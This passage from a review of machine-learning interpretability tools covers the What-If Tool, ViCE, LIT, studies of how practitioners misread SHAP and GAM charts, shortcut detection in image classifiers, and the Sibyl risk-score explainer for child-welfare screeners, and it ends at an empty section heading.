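| Age | 42 | 35 | 7 / 14 | 0.50 |
| Weekly hours | 40 | 46 | 6 / 12 | 0.50 |
| Capital gain | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 / 7,500 | 0.40 |
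| Occupation | Sales | Teaching | 10 × 0.1² | 0.10 |
| Sex | Female | Male | 0.678² + 0.322² | 0.56 |
| Total | | | | 2.06 |

Users can instead choose the square root of the sum of squares, which is 0.99 for Ana and Ben and gives more weight to large single differences. Wexler and colleagues made the plain sum the default because non-experts find it more intuitive.

The distance helps explain the counterfactual in the census example. With the same standard deviation, a person with no capital gain is 0.45 away from the selected person on that feature, and a person with a gain of 20,000 is 2.2 away. There are also far more people without a gain. The nearest counterfactual was therefore likely to have no gain, even though a large gain would also have raised the score.

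Oddly, a difference in occupation adds only 0.10 to the distance, as much as 1.4 years of age, while a difference in sex adds 0.56. This is because two people seldom share an occupation when there are many. A difference in a feature with hundreds of evenly spread values adds almost nothing, so the nearest counterfactual will often differ in that feature. People who want to measure similarity differently can write their own distance function in the notebook version, according to *What-if tool*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

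### Thresholds and fairness

A classifier's score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. In the What-If Tool, users can set how much weight a false alarm carries relative to a missed case, and the tool finds the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors on the loaded data. If both errors have equal weight, this is the threshold with the highest accuracy. A clinic that screens for cancer would give missed cases more weight and get a lower threshold.

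Users can also divide the data by one or two features, such as sex and race, and compare the errors in each group. The tool can then set a separate threshold for each group to meet a chosen definition of fairness. In Google's sample, 97 of the 339 men (29%) and 18 of the 161 women (11%) had high incomes. Under *demographic parity*, the model must predict a high income for similar shares of men and women, so the tool raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women. Other options equalise accuracy or opportunity.

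*Equal opportunity* usually means that the model recognises the same share of the actual positive cases in each group, but Wexler and colleagues define it as similar shares of correct predictions among the people the model labels positive. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, if there are 100 high earners of each sex, the model might label 80 women as high earners, 60 of them correctly, and 100 men, 75 of them correctly. In both groups 75% of the positive labels are correct, but the model finds only 60% of the high-earning women and 75% of the high-earning men. Anyone who reports a result from this control should say which quantity it equalised.

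### Two bugs that error rates had not revealed

A researcher at a large technology company used the tool on a regression model already in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 random test cases, edited single values, and then looked at the partial dependence plots. One feature's plot was completely flat for every case, although the researcher had expected the feature to matter a great deal. The researcher checked the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model when it made live predictions. The bug had gone unnoticed for some time. In *The What-If Tool*, the post announcing the tool's release, Wexler (2018) mentions a team at Google that found an ignored feature in the same way, possibly in the same model.

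A flat plot doesn't prove there is a bug, because the model may have learned that the feature is useless. This one was suspicious only because the researcher knew what the feature should do.

In the other case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a health measurement from an earlier one. The versions were trained on different data, prepared by slightly different code. The older version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer then plotted the value to be predicted against the earlier measurement for both training sets. In the older set, the value to be predicted was almost always higher, which made no sense for this measurement. The code that prepared that set had swapped the first and last measurements. If a patient's blood pressure fell from 150 to 140, for example, the model would have learned to predict 150 from 140.

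The usual tests could not expose this bug because the same faulty code had prepared the test data. As the engineer put it, "the model was just solving a different problem." Comparing two models and viewing the data in a scatterplot exposed the bug, and the engineer did not need to edit any inputs.

Wexler and colleagues selected these cases, and the accounts don't include how many people used the tool without finding anything. Still, both bugs affected real models that their owners had already tested, which is better evidence that the tool is useful than a demonstration on public data.

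### Boston police stops

A group of MIT students used the tool to study whether the Boston police were fair in deciding whom to frisk. The city has published more than 150,000 records of police encounters from 2011 to 2015. The students trained a linear classifier on a sample of them to predict whether officers searched or frisked the person. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place of the encounter, and the officer's identity.

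The students concentrated on encounters with a score close to 0.5, edited their details, and compared the encounters with their nearest counterfactuals. As they had expected, age, gender and race mattered. But many encounters differed from their nearest counterfactual only in the officer and the date and time. The students concluded that the officer was the most important input, which they had not anticipated.

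The experiments show that changing the officer can change the model's prediction, but they are weaker evidence that the officer is the most important feature. When an encounter's score is near 0.5, even a small change in the score can change the prediction. The distance measure also makes this finding more likely. If the tool treated the officer as a category, and 500 officers had each made the same number of stops, a different officer would add only 500 × (1/500)² = 0.002 to the distance. A difference in gender would add 0.82 if 90% of the people stopped were men. The search would then return an encounter with another officer long before one with a person of another gender, even if both features affected the score equally. Retraining the model without the officer's identity and measuring the loss of accuracy would be a fairer test.

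Conclusions about the police need further assumptions. The students' model is a surrogate for the officers' decisions, and Wexler and colleagues do not report how often it matched them. An officer's identity may be a proxy for something else, such as an assignment to a unit that looks for weapons, or a habit of recording some encounters and not others. And unless the students added combined features, a linear model gives race the same weight for every officer, so it could not show that some officers treat Black and white people differently while others do not.

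The data leaves out people the police did not stop. If officers stop members of one group on slight suspicion but members of another only on strong suspicion, the first group might be frisked in a smaller share of stops. A model trained on these records would then make the police look lenient towards that group.

The students also used the fairness controls and concluded that white people had the most advantage, Hispanic people a slight advantage, Black people a slight disadvantage, and Asian people a significant disadvantage. A prediction counts as "correct" in this model if it matches what the police did, so equal opportunity compares how well the model reproduces police decisions for each group. It doesn't measure whether the frisks were justified, because a model that perfectly copied a biased department's decisions would satisfy it.

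### From activists to engineers

The students came closest to the people Google first designed the tool for. Wexler and colleagues originally had data journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind. After tests with users, they narrowed the audience to people with some experience of machine learning, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers, because the tool requires a trained model and a dataset. Activists usually have no access to the model they want to examine, and the students had to build one before they could use the tool.

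The tool removed much of the programming from each experiment. Wexler and colleagues developed it over 15 months with feedback from users. Four teams and eight individuals at Google tried an early version on their own models, first while thinking aloud and then for two to three weeks in their daily work. Five novices later brought their own data to a workshop, and more than 70 people attended another at Harvard. Wexler and colleagues learned from these sessions what people wanted and what confused them, but they do not report testing whether users drew correct conclusions.

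At first, moving a threshold in the What-If Tool immediately rearranged the dots for all the cases. This kind of fast, linked response was common practice in visual analytics, and Shneiderman had recommended it, but users found the constant movement confusing, and it slowed the display. The designers replaced the dots with a steadier table and curve. The table counts correct and incorrect predictions, and the curve plots the share of positive cases the model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold.

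The change suits the task because someone who moves a threshold wants to know how it affects the totals, and 500 moving dots make the totals harder to see. The designers kept the dots in the view used for studying individual cases.

### People who could not exist

The main objection to this kind of experiment is that changing only one feature can create a person who could not exist. The census data has a column for sex and another for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". If an analyst changes only a married man's sex to female, the record still lists the person as a husband. The data also records education twice, as a level and as a number, so changing only the level can produce someone with a doctorate and nine years of schooling.

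The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them is an extrapolation that may have little to do with its output for real people. A partial dependence plot includes many of these extrapolations without marking them.

How serious this is depends on the question. Realism didn't matter for the researcher with the flat plot, since a model that never receives a feature will ignore every value of it. It matters much more when asking, as Wexler and colleagues suggest, whether a woman would have got a loan if she had been a man. Changing only her sex tests whether the model uses sex directly. If the model relies on occupation or working hours, which differ between men and women on average, the edit doesn't change them, so the prediction may stay the same. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the model treats the sexes alike.

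Even a possible input value may have stood for something the analyst doesn't expect in the training data. In Prospector, a tool that Krause, Perer and Ng presented in 2016, users drag sliders to create a fictional patient and watch the predicted risk of disease change. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* describes a model in which risk should have risen with blood glucose, but the partial dependence plot dipped at the average value. Many patients had no glucose result, and the developers had filled the gaps with the average, so the model had learned to treat that value as uninformative.

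The plot exposed a fault in the data, as Prospector is meant to do. But a doctor who lowers a diabetic patient's glucose value to the average in the tool, to see the benefit of treatment, would get a misleading answer because the model would respond partly as if the patient had never had the test.

Several features of these tools reduce the problem:

| Remedy | Tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
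| Grey out impossible values, and move the slider back to the last possible one | Prospector | Impossible combinations of possible values |
| Compare with the nearest real case | What-If Tool | The nearest case may differ in many ways |
| Show how common each value is | What-If Tool | Rare combinations of common values |
| Base small changes on similar cases in the data | Learning Interpretability Tool | Places where the data has few similar cases |

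Comparison with a real case is the most dependable method, because the person exists. In the census example, it also corrected the impression the edit gave. But it offers less control, since the analyst has to accept whatever differences the nearest person has. The analyst can also change related features together, such as sex and relationship, but has to know which features are related.

### Searching for the smallest change: ViCE

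*Visual Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020) presents ViCE, a tool that searches for a small set of changes to an input that would change the model's decision. It is intended for people who deal with clients, such as doctors, admissions staff and loan officers. A loan officer could use it to find which changes would lead to approval for a refused client, instead of trying them one by one.

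The algorithm behind the hospital tool deletes yes-or-no features until the output changes. ViCE adapts it to numerical features. It divides each feature into ten bins, of which the middle eight are each half a standard deviation wide. The software tries moving each feature one bin up and one bin down, and keeps the single move that brings the score closest to the other side of the threshold. It repeats this until the prediction changes, but stops if it would have to change more than five features or move one by more than five bins.

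This method is fast but does not always find the smallest change. Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.40 and needs 0.50. Shortening the loan by one bin adds 0.07, but shortening it further adds nothing. Raising savings by one bin adds 0.05, and raising them by a second bin adds another 0.06. ViCE shortens the loan first, because that single step adds the most, and then raises savings by one bin to reach 0.52. Its explanation changes two features, although raising savings alone by two bins would have reached 0.51.

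The display has a column for each feature. Shading shows which values are common in the data, and arrows run from the client's current value to the suggested one. Users can lock features that the client cannot change, such as age, and search again.

Gomez and colleagues show this with a real homeowner's credit application. The model gave the applicant a 29% probability of being a good risk. ViCE suggested many more credit accounts in good standing, much more time since the last missed payment, and slightly more recent credit enquiries. When they locked the features that take time to change, ViCE suggested a longer average credit history instead. When they locked that too, it found no solution within its limits. They concluded that the model relied heavily on time for this applicant, who could do little to get a quick approval.

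ViCE can also suggest combinations of feature values that could not occur. A client who waits a year after a missed payment will usually have an older credit history too, but the software changes each feature separately. Locks prevent changes to chosen features but don't keep the others consistent.

Its suggestions can also be bad advice. A lender would not normally expect more credit enquiries to make someone a better risk. In another of the paper's examples, a model wrongly classifies a patient as at risk of diabetes. Higher blood pressure and thicker skin folds are suggested to change the prediction, but higher blood pressure would not make the patient healthier. A developer might take the suggestion as a sign that the model has learned something strange, but the intended users, who deal with clients and may not know how the model works, are more likely to pass it on to them.

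The What-If Tool avoids some of this by showing a real person, while ViCE usually gives a shorter, more practical answer. ViCE has other limits. It cannot properly handle categories such as occupation, it works only for models with two outcomes, and it can display only about 30 features. Gomez and colleagues chose the example and did the analysis themselves, and they report no test with loan officers or doctors.

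### What has replaced the What-If Tool

Google no longer maintains the What-If Tool. The last version of the TensorBoard plugin, 1.8.1, dates from January 2022, according to *What-If Tool TensorBoard Plugin* (2022), a page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The notebook version was also at 1.8.1 in November 2026 and could still be downloaded. According to TensorBoard's release notes, the plugin is unsupported, and the dashboard now redirects users to Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) to avoid compatibility errors. AI Platform Prediction, an older Google Cloud service through which the What-If Tool could reach a model, has also gone out of use. Google Cloud set its shutdown date as 31 January 2025.

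LIT began in 2020 as a tool for language models. *New features and new data modalities in LIT* (Wexler, 2021) announced a version that also accepted images and tables and included many of the What-If Tool's features, such as partial dependence plots and separate thresholds for groups. For tables, it can search for minimal changes to a case, based on similar examples in the data. This combines ViCE's search with the What-If Tool's use of real cases, and should produce fewer cases that describe people who couldn't exist. LIT can also compare more than two models, which the What-If Tool could not.

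LIT's development seems to have slowed. Version 1.3.1, released on 20 December 2024 (Google, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024), was still the latest in November 2026. The project's website, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, describes LIT as a tool for researchers and practitioners, leaving out the journalists and activists for whom Google had designed its predecessor.

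## Whether data scientists read the charts correctly: the InterpretML and SHAP study

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), data scientists used charts from two popular tools, InterpretML and SHAP, on data with deliberate faults. Most of them missed most of the faults, although they felt confident that they understood the charts.

### How to read the two kinds of chart

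One of the tools was InterpretML, a free software package. According to *InterpretML* (2019), it offers both readable "glassbox" models and methods for explaining black boxes. The study used one of the readable models, a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_m(x_m)$$

Suppose the curve for weekly working hours is at 0.2 for 40 hours and at 0.8 for 50. Moving from 40 to 50 hours then raises a person's score by 0.6, whatever their age or education. The score is in log-odds, so a rise from −1 to −0.4 raises the predicted probability from 27% to 40%. A reader can use the curve to work out what the model would predict if one feature changed. Because the curve is part of the model, it shows exactly how the model uses that feature.

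The other tool was the SHAP package, which the researchers used to explain a black box made of many decision trees. In a SHAP chart for one person, each bar is a feature's share of the gap between that person's prediction and the average. For example, take an invented model that predicts the chance of a high income from two facts, with a quarter of the population in each cell:

| | Short hours | Long hours |
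|---|---|---|
| No degree | 20% | 20% |
| Degree | 30% | 70% |

The average prediction is 35% overall, 50% for people with a degree, and 45% for people who work long hours. Dana has a degree and works long hours, so her prediction is 70%. SHAP splits the 35-point difference between her prediction and the overall average among her features. It reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

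| Order | Degree adds | Long hours add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree first | 50 − 35 = 15 | 70 − 50 = 20 | 35 |
| Hours first | 70 − 45 = 25 | 45 − 35 = 10 | 35 |
| Average | 20 | 15 | 35 |

The correct reading is that long hours account for 15 of the 35 points between Dana's prediction and the average. If she worked less, her prediction would fall by 40 points, to 30%, rather than by 15.

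The same mistake can produce useless advice. Eli has no degree and works short hours, and the model predicts 20% for him. His scores are −10 for education and −5 for hours. The model would still predict 20% if he worked longer, even though the negative bar for hours seems to suggest that he should. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that published papers have made this kind of error, claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.

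### Six interviews and eleven observed sessions

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about problems in their daily work. Five of the six problems they described were with data, such as missing values, and the sixth was the difficulty of improving a model by studying a few errors.

The researchers then built these problems into a task for 11 other data scientists. They used census records from 1994 and an income model like the ones in the What-If Tool's demonstration. Six participants worked with the GAM and five with SHAP. Each had a printed tutorial and a computational notebook with the data, the model and the charts. They answered ten questions, six of which were related to the problems. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found if the participant's answer showed any confusion or suspicion, or mentioned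 a need for more tests.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a level and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
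| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The first four problems were faults in the data. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice one and did so 11 times. They did much better on the last two problems, but the questions about those almost revealed the answer, and people can doubt a model trained on data from 1994 without looking at a chart.

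On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

### A survey with scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. Each participant saw a tutorial and charts from one of the two tools. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

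People who saw the GAM charts answered factual questions about them more accurately than those who saw SHAP charts, and found the task less demanding. Scrambling did not change this, as one would expect, because a person can correctly read the third-highest bar even if its label is wrong.

Scrambling lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, more so with the GAM than with SHAP. But it did not make them significantly more likely to voice suspicions or less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for deployment, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating.

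The survey also asked what the axes of each chart represented. One axis always showed a score, which very few people could explain:

| Description of the score axis | Chart for one person | Chart for one feature | Chart for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

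Many participants thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income category. Asking them to define the score is a demanding test, because someone may rank features correctly without being able to define it. But a person who mistakes the score for a prediction will make mistakes on tasks that involve more than ranking.

### Misreading a chart and trusting it too much

Many participants in the observed sessions misread the charts by comparing bars in two charts that had different scales. Confusing a SHAP score with a prediction is also a misreading. Better labels, matching scales and training could prevent such errors.

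Over-trust can occur even when someone reads the chart correctly. One participant saw that the age of 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, admitted not knowing why, and concluded that it "makes sense". The participant was right that the model favoured 38-year-olds, but accepted this as a fact about incomes instead of checking the ages in the data.

Another participant did check, by comparing average ages, and gave the highest confidence rating when the result agreed with SHAP. But the comparison used the same altered ages as the model, so it was bound to agree.

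Participants also made up reasons for what they saw. One suggested that the model scored widowed people higher because they inherit assets. Another, looking at scrambled charts, found it sensible that being white, married and college-educated indicated a high income. People can easily invent such explanations for familiar subjects, and an explanation that fits a scrambled chart cannot be evidence that the model is sound.

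Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. But two of the 11 in the observed sessions made little use of their tool because it didn't explain as much or as clearly as they had expected.

Survey participants with more experience tended to be less confident in the model, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was −0.27, so experience accounts for only about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the scrambled charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

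### Working without the charts

The 2020 study had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts helped or harmed. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison in an experiment with 119 practitioners. One group got an ordinary notebook and had to write or find code for most explanations. The other groups got GAM charts, SHAP charts or an interactive tool (Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool). All groups answered five multiple-choice questions about the income data and the model.

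| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notebook | 19.7 minutes | 59.2% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 minutes | 44.2% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42.4% | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 40.9% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 minutes | 41.7% | 4.7 |

Two of the five options in every question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The four groups with tools scored barely higher.

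The design somewhat disadvantaged people who saw the charts, because one wrong option in each question was meant to match whatever looked most obvious in the chart. The notebook group was less exposed to this problem, but they could see some of the same information by opening hints, and used about three of the five hints on average.

The researchers had expected interaction to make people think more carefully, but it didn't, and participants complained about the number of controls. This is a serious result for visual analytics, which relies on interaction. Still, the participants used general tools briefly on an unfamiliar model, while people at the hospital and Google spent longer working with their own models.

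### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A careful reader could at least see the spike at 38 in the income data, but some faults never appear in the cases an analyst happens to examine. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal such faults in image classifiers.

The researchers used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a false signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. A model trained on these images could use the tag as a shortcut and ignore the bones.

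To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the model *f* did not assign to the marked class *c*, added the signal and measured how often the prediction switched to *c*:

$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\left[f(x+\text{signal})=c\;\middle|\;f(x)\neq c\right]$$

Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model.

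Four attribution methods, which highlight influential pixels, could show the shortcut when the image contained a visible signal. On hand X-rays with the tag, their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. For the blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.21. When the tag was present but the model ignored it, the maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the model uses it.

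An analyst who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On these images, the maps for faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with the fourth. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. They still conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. An analyst with one model has no normal version to compare it with, and a map of an image without a tag can't point to the tag.

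*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply, proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. But a statistical measure can pick up differences that a person would miss, so it matters what people do with the explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible false signals. The table shows the median ratings:

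| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, so people became more cautious but did not reject it. The median fell below the midpoint only among people who had both a warning and concept scores. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on an idea that the analyst supplies through example images, such as pictures with a tag. The most successful method therefore requires the analyst to specify the suspected cause in advance.

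### What to do before deployment

Charts without obvious problems are weak evidence that a model is safe to deploy. A team can learn more by listing possible shortcuts with people who know how the data was produced, then testing each one. For example, a radiographer may know that one hospital tags its X-rays, and a clerk may know that the software fills in missing ages with the average.

The spurious score can serve as such a test. Suppose the team takes 400 untagged X-rays that the model does not classify as pre-puberty and adds the tag to each. If 352 of the predictions change to pre-puberty, the score is 0.88, and the team should not deploy the model. Attribution maps can support the test if they come from images that contain the suspected signal and they explain the class associated with that signal.

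For the income model, the team could draw a partial dependence plot for age in one-year steps. A jump at 38 would show that the model treats that age differently, and the original records would show why. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images, so their figures may not apply to tabular data, but this kind of test works for both as long as the team can run the model.

### Better training

Everyone in the 2020 study had a tutorial, so a tutorial alone is not enough to ensure that data scientists read the charts correctly. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which includes interviews with ten practitioners, argues that every interpretability tool should include well-designed tutorials, even for experienced users.

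Recent evidence suggests that general expertise changes people's mistakes more than it removes them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) observed 12 experts and 11 novices who used SHAP to explore data on *Titanic* passengers. Experts began with hypotheses and used SHAP selectively to check them. Novices based their whole understanding on the charts and tended to accept them as the truth.

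But novices answered 80.9% of ten questions correctly and experts 74.2%. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the experts did better. They skimmed the charts, and several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. Only two correctly told these sources apart. Naqvi and colleagues see a risk of over-use among novices and under-use among experts.

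Explanations may also be least helpful to people who know little about AI. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), HR managers rated a recruiting system's interface slightly higher when it included explanations, but the increase came mostly from managers with at least moderate knowledge of AI. The study's ratings measured the managers' opinions of the interface, not whether they understood it.

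### Warnings in the interface

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were good at reading what an explanation stated but struggled to recognise what it left open. A warning can help by telling them what a chart does not show.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested warnings about questions a chart cannot answer. Most of its 316 participants knew little about AI. One group saw SHAP charts for credit applicants with a short description. A second group could also ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when the chart could not answer a question and why. For a third group, the chatbot also gave a different explanation that could answer the question. No one could use the chatbot during the final test, in which "cannot tell from this explanation" was the right answer to six of the ten questions.

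| Support | All questions | Questions the chart could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and short description | 49.3% | 67.6% | about 37% |
| Warning | 61.5% | 79.2% | about 50% |
| Warning and second explanation | 76.0% | 80.4% | about 73% |

The last column follows from the other two. People had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, because that would have lowered their scores on the questions the chart could answer.

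The second explanation seems to need the warning to be effective. When Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people before the experiment, they found that showing three kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably correct mistakes. Participants stuck to the chart they liked best and took any agreement with the others as confirmation. Linked views could have the same effect.

This is the best recent evidence that an interface can reduce misreading. It is weaker evidence about over-trust, because participants did not have to find a fault in the model or decide whether to deploy it, and they were tested immediately after practicing. They were also not data scientists.

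### Starting from a hypothesis

One participant in the 2020 study said that without a hypothesis, "it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me". The researcher who used the What-If Tool to find a bug did have a hypothesis, which was that the feature with the flat plot would matter. If analysts write down what they expect before opening a chart, they can see when an odd result contradicts it, and it is harder for them to invent an explanation to fit the result.

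*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a small study of a different kind of system, supports the idea. It asked people to state what was wrong with a software agent and then check their answer. Six of the eight people who could request videos of specific behaviour revised their hypotheses, compared with one person in the group that saw preselected highlights. The group that could request videos was also better at identifying the fault.

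Testing hypotheses misses shortcuts that nobody thinks of, so some researchers use software to suggest possible ones. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. For each cue that tends to accompany a label, it checks how the classifier labels texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. Suppose a director's name usually appears in positive film reviews. If the model mistakes 30% of the negative reviews that contain the name for positive ones, but only 10% of those without it, it is probably relying on the name. *UNMASK* then runs a causal test, using altered texts, on the cues that pass this statistical screen.

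Automatic searches can only find concepts they can isolate. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as possible concepts. It separated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the images they tested, and was ineffective for the stripes and the blurred background.

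## Helping social workers read a risk score: Sibyl

Child-welfare staff in the United States often have only a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a family, and in some counties a model gives them a risk score to consider. They know about families and the law but usually have no training in machine learning, unlike the data scientists in the InterpretML study. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe a tool they developed with social workers in Larimer County, Colorado, to show the reasons behind such a score.

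### The decision and the score

A case begins when someone, often a teacher or a doctor, reports a concern about a child. A supervisor sends urgent cases straight to an investigator, and a team of social workers discusses most of the others the next day. The team spends five to ten minutes on each case, much of it weighing risk factors, such as the child being very young, against protective factors, such as a trusted adult in the child's life.

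A missed case can leave a child with an abuser, while a needless investigation can distress a family and damage a parent's career. US agencies received 4.3 million referrals in 2018, investigated 56% of them, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the cases they investigated.

The county's model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and converts the result to a score from 1 to 20. It is a linear regression, a type of model many researchers consider readable, but with 461 inputs, including ages, past referrals and court cases, its formula is too long to read during a team meeting.

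### What the staff found hard

The researchers spent two days in December 2019 watching the staff work without the model. They then gave three teams, totaling 19 social workers and supervisors, some of the county's past referrals with the model's scores. Each team decided seven to nine cases and explained how it had used the scores.

Zytek and colleagues identified four problems. The teams did not trust the score and tended to ignore it when it contradicted their own judgement. They had no good way to resolve such disagreements, though one team reviewed a family's history again after a surprisingly high score. They were unsure what the score meant. They also had ethical concerns, especially that people might stop thinking critically once they saw the number.

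The scale is easy to misread. Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together* that, for a similar score in a Colorado county, the removal risk was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Someone who reads a score of 15 out of 20 as a 75% risk overestimates it by a factor of five.

Zytek and colleagues ruled out a fifth problem, that the model might predict something unhelpful, because its developers had designed it for this decision. That conclusion is debatable because the team has to respond to the present allegation, while the model that Grimon and Mills studied does not use the allegation and relies mainly on the family's history. A child with no history could get a low score even if the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Explaining the score can show that it leaves out the allegation but can't correct the omission.

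### Five displays

The researchers designed five displays and showed drafts to the staff:

| Display | What it shows | Problems it addresses | First reaction of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score | All four | The most interesting display |
| Sandbox | The new score after a change to the inputs | Disagreement, ethics | People might take it as advice |
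| Similar Cases | What happened in past cases with similar facts | Trust, ethics | It could bias decisions |
| Global Factor Importance | Which factors matter most to the model overall | Trust, meaning of the score | Better for training |
| Factor Distributions | Facts about past children with a given score, and how many the authorities removed | Trust, meaning of the score | Better for training |

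Case-Specific Details is a table of SHAP attributions. A red bar pointing right marks a factor that raised the score, and a blue bar pointing left marks one that lowered it. If a team thinks a score is too high, it can check whether the model used a fact the team had overlooked, or gave a lot of weight to something the team considers minor. At the staff's request, the researchers added a view that shows risk and protective factors side by side, the way the teams already listed them.

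To calculate Global Factor Importance, the software shuffles one factor's values among the children and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. If they become much worse, the model depends on that factor in general, but this result does not explain any one child's score.

The Similar Cases display finds the past cases with the closest values, weighting every factor equally, and lines up their histories on a timeline. The staff objected that their profession discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another, since this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a team investigates a family because it resembles one whose child was removed, the extra scrutiny can make removal more likely. County officials thought the display could help them review odd predictions afterwards, but the researchers left it out of the user study.

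### Testing Sibyl with 13 screeners

Zytek and colleagues tested the other four displays with 12 data scientists and social scientists, then with 13 of the county's screeners. Participants watched a short video and worked through seven cases. Each case combined a real description from a past referral (with the names changed) and artificial data about the family. They decided whether to investigate, rated their confidence and their trust in the score, and marked the displays that helped them.

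| Display | Screeners found it helpful (73 case reviews) | Other participants (75 case reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor Distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global Factor Importance | 0% | 0% |

Screeners clearly preferred Case-Specific Details, though it probably helped that Sibyl opened on that display by default. Screeners in a hurry may not have had time for a second display, and the Sandbox is useful only to someone who already has a what-if question. Screeners mostly wanted information about the child whose case they were reviewing, and few wanted to know how the model worked in general.

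The screeners said the model had influenced them "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6% of cases, compared with 46.4% for the other participants. One of those other participants did not understand a case at all and deferred to the model completely. This person also had access to the explanations, so offering them does not always prevent over-reliance.

The screeners also commented on what made them trust the model more or less. The researchers sorted 41 comments from cases where trust was at least moderate, and 21 mentioned Case-Specific Details. In another 13, screeners said that the score or the explanation matched their own view. That is a natural reason to trust a model, but a score cannot correct people's mistakes if they trust it only when they already agree with it.

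The study measured participants' opinions rather than the quality of their decisions. Participants chose whether to investigate, but the family data was artificial, so the researchers had no real outcomes to judge those choices against. They also had no comparison group that saw only the score. The artificial data may also have affected trust, since one screener noticed discrepancies between the referral and the information in the tool.

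### Rewording the model's features

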